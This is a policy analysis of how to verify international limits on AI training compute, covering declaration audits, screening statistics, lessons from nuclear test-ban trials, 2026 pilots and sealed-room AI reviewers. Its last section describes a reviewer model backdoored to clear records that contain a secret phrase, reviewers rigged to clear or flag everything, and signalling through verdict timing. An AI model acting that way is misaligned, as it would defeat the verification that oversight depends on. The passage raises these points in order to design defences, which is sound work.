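*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal to slow AI research inside companies, contains the most detailed recent design for declarations. Each company would log all its computing, recording the chip-hours, user, time and data for each job. Software and staff would then separate work that makes models more capable from all other work, such as serving customers. Every two weeks the company would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them.

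Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other" research, selected at random in proportion to their computing. If a disguised training run accounted for 3.2% of that computing, each report would have a 62% chance of including it. Even then, the auditor could expose a well-disguised run only by comparing the description with the code or rerunning part of the job.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That figure is an estimate for a system that does not exist yet. An error of 6% might be small enough to check that a company had cut its research computing by half, but it is too large for a ban on individual runs. At the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example, 6% of the computing over 90 days is 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly two forbidden runs.

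Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that auditors have to check both that the visible computing matches the declaration and that no computing is hidden. A company could pass the first check while breaking the rules on machines the auditors had never seen, so declarations depend on the chip register.

### One year of screening

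Suppose 1,000 registered sites each report weekly, producing 52,000 reports a year. In a year without violations, the automatic comparison flags 5% of them, or 2,600. Combining these alerts with other signals, such as network traffic, leaves 260 for analysts to review. The analysts clear nine in ten and send the other 26 to the operators with questions, an average of one every two weeks. The 260 reviews take four hours each, or 1,040 hours in total, about two-thirds of one person's working year.

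Now suppose one site hides a 90-day training run, which adds 13 weeks of violation. The three stages catch 95%, 90% and 90% of violating weeks, so each violating week has a 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 77% chance of reaching an enquiry.

| Stage | Lawful site-weeks left | Violating site-weeks left | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | about 52,000 | 13 | 0.03% |
| Flagged by automatic comparison | 2,600 | 12.4 | 0.5% |
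| Left after combining signals | 260 | 11.1 | 4% |
| Left after analysts' review | 26 | 10.0 | 28% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule in the form

odds after = odds before × (*s*₁/*f*₁) × (*s*₂/*f*₂) × (*s*₃/*f*₃)

where *s* is the share of violations that a stage passes on and *f* the share of lawful cases. The odds start at 1 to 4,000. The stages multiply them by 19, 9 and 9, which brings them to about 0.38 to 1, or 28%. That is enough to justify questions and probably a visit, but far too little for an accusation.

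Missing a run would be much worse than spending extra hours on review, so the verifier could send analysts more cases. If it passed on 1,040 site-weeks instead of 260, the reviews would take 4,160 hours, which fewer than three full-time analysts could cover. If the looser rule let the middle stage catch 97% of violations instead of 90%, the chance of catching a violating week would rise from 77% to 83%. Enquiries would also rise from 26 to 104 a year, and operators would have to answer four times as many questions about lawful work. That still looks manageable beside the IAEA's workload, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues put at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

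### When the errors are not independent

These figures assume that each stage makes its mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 520 of the 2,600 false alerts come from weather simulations whose readings look like training on every instrument, and that analysts see only those readings. The later stages would remove most of the other false alerts but none of these. Analysts would then review 728 cases and send about 541 to operators, more than ten a week instead of one every two weeks.

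If the analysts could also read job records and recognised nine in ten of the simulations, about 73 enquiries would remain. They should not permanently clear a site on the grounds that it runs weather models, since an operator could then disguise training as weather modelling. Occasionally rerunning a small sample of the simulations would make this riskier for the operator.

Shared errors affect missed violations differently. If all three stages tend to miss the same well-disguised weeks, more of the remaining violations pass every stage, and the chance of detection in a single week could rise from 77% to as much as 90%. The danger is that a disguise that works one week will probably work the next. The table compares independent weekly errors with a case where one violator in five has a disguise that works throughout the run. Both cases assume a 77% chance of detection in a single week.

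| Weeks of violation observed | Chance of at least one enquiry, independent errors | Same, if one disguise in five always works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 95% | 80% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 80% |
| 13 | over 99.99% | 80% |

Repeated observation greatly reduces random errors but does not help against a disguise that works every time. A verifier should therefore change its tests during the year and make some visits that do not depend on alerts. If only 100 of the 1,000 sites had enough chips for a forbidden run, 50 random visits a year to those sites would give the verifier about a one in eight chance of visiting the right site during any given 13-week run.

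Repeated enquiries at one site also help to distinguish lasting causes from chance. If the 26 false enquiries fell at random among 1,000 sites, the chance that at least one site would receive three or more in a year would be about 0.3%. Three enquiries at one site in a year therefore almost certainly have a lasting cause, which could be a violation, a faulty meter or unusual but lawful work.

### Where compute differs from nuclear material

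AI training has no fixed signature, unlike plutonium, which emits the same kinds of radiation in every country, whatever engineers do. A meter's readings depend on the chips, the software and how the operator divides the work, and the operator can alter all three.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 inspection rules still largely hold. An agreement that named a particular detector could be out of date before all its parties had ratified it. The agreement could instead specify what share of staged violations a detector must catch, and let a technical body replace the detector if it falls below that share.

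A compute verifier would also have to stage violations to test its detector, because it would lack real ones. The IDC can test its software on earthquakes every day, but without staged violations, a compute verifier that found nothing could not tell whether everyone was complying or its detector had stopped working.

Secrecy is a greater obstacle to monitoring AI compute than to monitoring most nuclear sites. A log of training jobs can show what a company will release next, whereas the weight of plutonium in a tank reveals little about the company's plans. A military cluster's log could be even more sensitive. Harack and colleagues use the term "transparency-security tradeoff" for cases where a state may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance would make it less secure. They recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors can visit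 the infrastructure without entering those sites.

Staffing would be harder too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate could train people for routine counting, but it would also need a few experts who understood new AI training methods as well as the operators did.

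Compute also has advantages over nuclear material for monitoring. Apart from the concentrated supply chain and the large power demand, the main one is that manufacturers can build in sensors that report the hardware's location and count how often it is used. Nobody can build such sensors into uranium.

Experts disagree about how soon such sensors could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, before production at scale, to "total impossibility". It suggests that meters added to existing chips could record energy use and communication and detect tampering, though they could not show what a chip was computing. Such meters could supply the automatic comparison while designers worked on more informative sensors.

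### Testing the system before a treaty

The test ban's monitoring system had years of trials before the treaty opened for signature. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international group of seismologists advising the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, ran the first, GSETT-1, in 1984. Console recounts in *The GSE Story* that participants mainly exchanged the stations' own measurements of their signals. According to a Conference on Disarmament document, the group agreed in 1987 on a second trial, GSETT-2, which would also involve exchanging the recordings themselves and processing them at several experimental data centres.

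In 1993, before treaty negotiations began in January 1994, the group decided to run a third trial, GSETT-3. According to NORSAR's *Norway's NDC* (1996), its two equally important purposes were to test a new design with a single data centre and to give the negotiators timely technical information. Full-scale operation began on 1 January 1995, so the system was producing results while diplomats were still working on the treaty text.

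NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) reviews the trial's first year. Forty-five countries supplied data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations. The plan had been for about 50 primary and 100 to 150 auxiliary stations. The trial showed that one centre staffed by people from many countries could process the data on time. In regions with enough stations, the network detected and located events about as well as theory had predicted.

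It also revealed problems that a design on paper probably would not have. Recruiting countries took much longer than expected, and some joined only after others gave them money or technical help. The data centre needed spare equipment to avoid losing data, and important parts of the system were not yet robust enough to meet the goal of at least 99% reliability. The network still needed much calibration to locate events within 1,000 km².

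Experts who knew the system but did not run it judged its performance. According to NORSAR's review, the group had learned from earlier trials to plan the evaluation before developing the system. Developers who choose the test afterwards can, even unintentionally, choose one their system passes.

GSETT-3 continued after the treaty opened for signature in 1996. The new organisation in Vienna took over the work on 20 February 2000, by which time the trial had received data from over 200 facilities, according to North and Stead. The treaty's monitoring system therefore began with tested software and trained people.

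A similar trial for compute would need staged violations, whereas GSETT-3 could rely on earthquakes for events to detect. GSETT-3's stated objectives also did not include catching a state trying to hide an explosion. Measuring a 77% detection rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 270 staged violations. If each used 3,200 chips for a week at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the chips alone would cost about $290 million.

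A cheaper test would use training that operators already planned to do. An operator could leave a lawful job out of its weekly declaration and tell only the trial's evaluators. The job would look just like a hidden run to the screening system and would cost almost nothing extra. A separate red team, assigned to try to defeat the system, could then disguise some of these jobs to measure how much detection fell.

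### The pilots of 2026

Interest in such tests grew after 28 July 2026, when leading figures from the major AI developers sent a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown, because a company that slowed down alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals. The letter also called for international coordination in building the tools.

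The hardware pilots are still small. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot of recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable, with DiFR, a method of checking a model's output against a rerun. Amodo is also working on power analysis and ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped. Its account does not yet give error rates.

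The startup Lucid Computing is testing how well such methods withstand attack. Its paper *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project at a government-funded research institute whose cluster continues its normal work during the tests. The institute runs the red team and sets the test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. The two agreed on publication rules before testing began, and according to Amodo's account, these rules also cover negative findings. Like GSETT-3, this arrangement keeps the evaluators separate from the builders, but it also adds an opponent, which GSETT-3 lacked.

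Lucid Computing also lets qualified researchers use its facility in Sunnyvale, California, for free if they commit to publishing their results. The facility has a single cabinet and is not a training cluster, so researchers can use it to learn how to install and maintain meters, but not to measure how well the meters identify a large training run.

These pilots resemble GSETT-1 more than GSETT-3 because they test components on racks or at one institute, and no group of governments is yet exchanging data from working sites. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools are not ready to deploy. If so, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. The tools would let the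 data centres start up again for permitted work. On this view, progress in verification makes a treaty less costly, which gives operators a commercial reason to help.

### Reviewers that release only a verdict

Analysts in the worked example would read 260 sets of records a year, many of them secret. An AI model could read them instead and report only whether the records were consistent with the declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) said that a mutually trusted AI system could verify complex claims without revealing sensitive information, but only if AI technology developed favourably. Models have since become much better at reading code and logs, and the harder problem is getting two rival governments to trust the same model.

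MIRI's technical governance team has a draft design that could accommodate one. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system that engineers could add to existing data centres and that would protect each side's secrets. With an AI reviewer added, a check could work like this:

1. Network taps record the cluster's traffic, and the operator commits to its job records by handing over hashes.
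2. The verifier selects some of the records at random.
3. The operator loads them into a computer in a sealed room with no connection to the outside.
4. The reviewer compares the records with the declaration and chooses one of three verdicts: consistent, inconsistent or undecided.
5. A simple device lets only the verdict out, and staff from both sides watch while the computer's memory is erased.

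In this design, each side needs to trust only its own small, simple devices, not the AI chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* separates the hardware that does the heavy computing from these devices, which hash data, compare results and control what leaves the room. They are much easier to inspect than a modern AI chip. Another option is confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks it unlikely to withstand every attack a state could attempt.

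An operator would want to know how much the verdicts could reveal. A choice among three answers carries at most 1.6 bits of information, so 260 verdicts carry about 410 bits. That is less than a line of text, but enough to reveal a 256-bit encryption key if the verifier could choose its questions freely. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance. The reviewer should also give its verdicts at set times, because it could otherwise signal information by how long it took.

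The verifier would need assurance that the records were genuine and that the reviewer was the agreed model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* addresses the first need by providing raw evidence of what a cluster did, though only for clusters the verifier knows about. To check the model, both sides could compare a hash of its weights before each session. A matching hash would show that nobody had replaced the model, but whoever trained it could still have taught it to clear any record containing a secret phrase. Planted test cases would reveal ordinary mistakes but probably not a phrase that only its author knew.

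One solution is for each side to bring its own reviewer. If both found a record consistent, the case would close. If both found it inconsistent, the operator would receive questions. If they disagreed or either was undecided, one analyst from each side would read the record in the sealed room. Suppose the reviewers always reach a verdict and err independently, each wrongly flagging 10% of lawful records and missing 10% of violations. About 47 of 260 lawful records would then need a joint reading, and only 1% of violations would get past both reviewers.

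A reviewer rigged to clear everything could not close a case that the other side's reviewer had flagged. A reviewer rigged to flag everything would send nearly all 260 records to the joint readers, who would need about as much time per side as in the original example. This would hurt the operator more, since foreign analysts would see almost all the selected records. The parties could prevent this with a yearly limit on joint readings, but once a verifier reached the limit, it would have to accept the decisions of the operator's reviewer or ask for an inspection.
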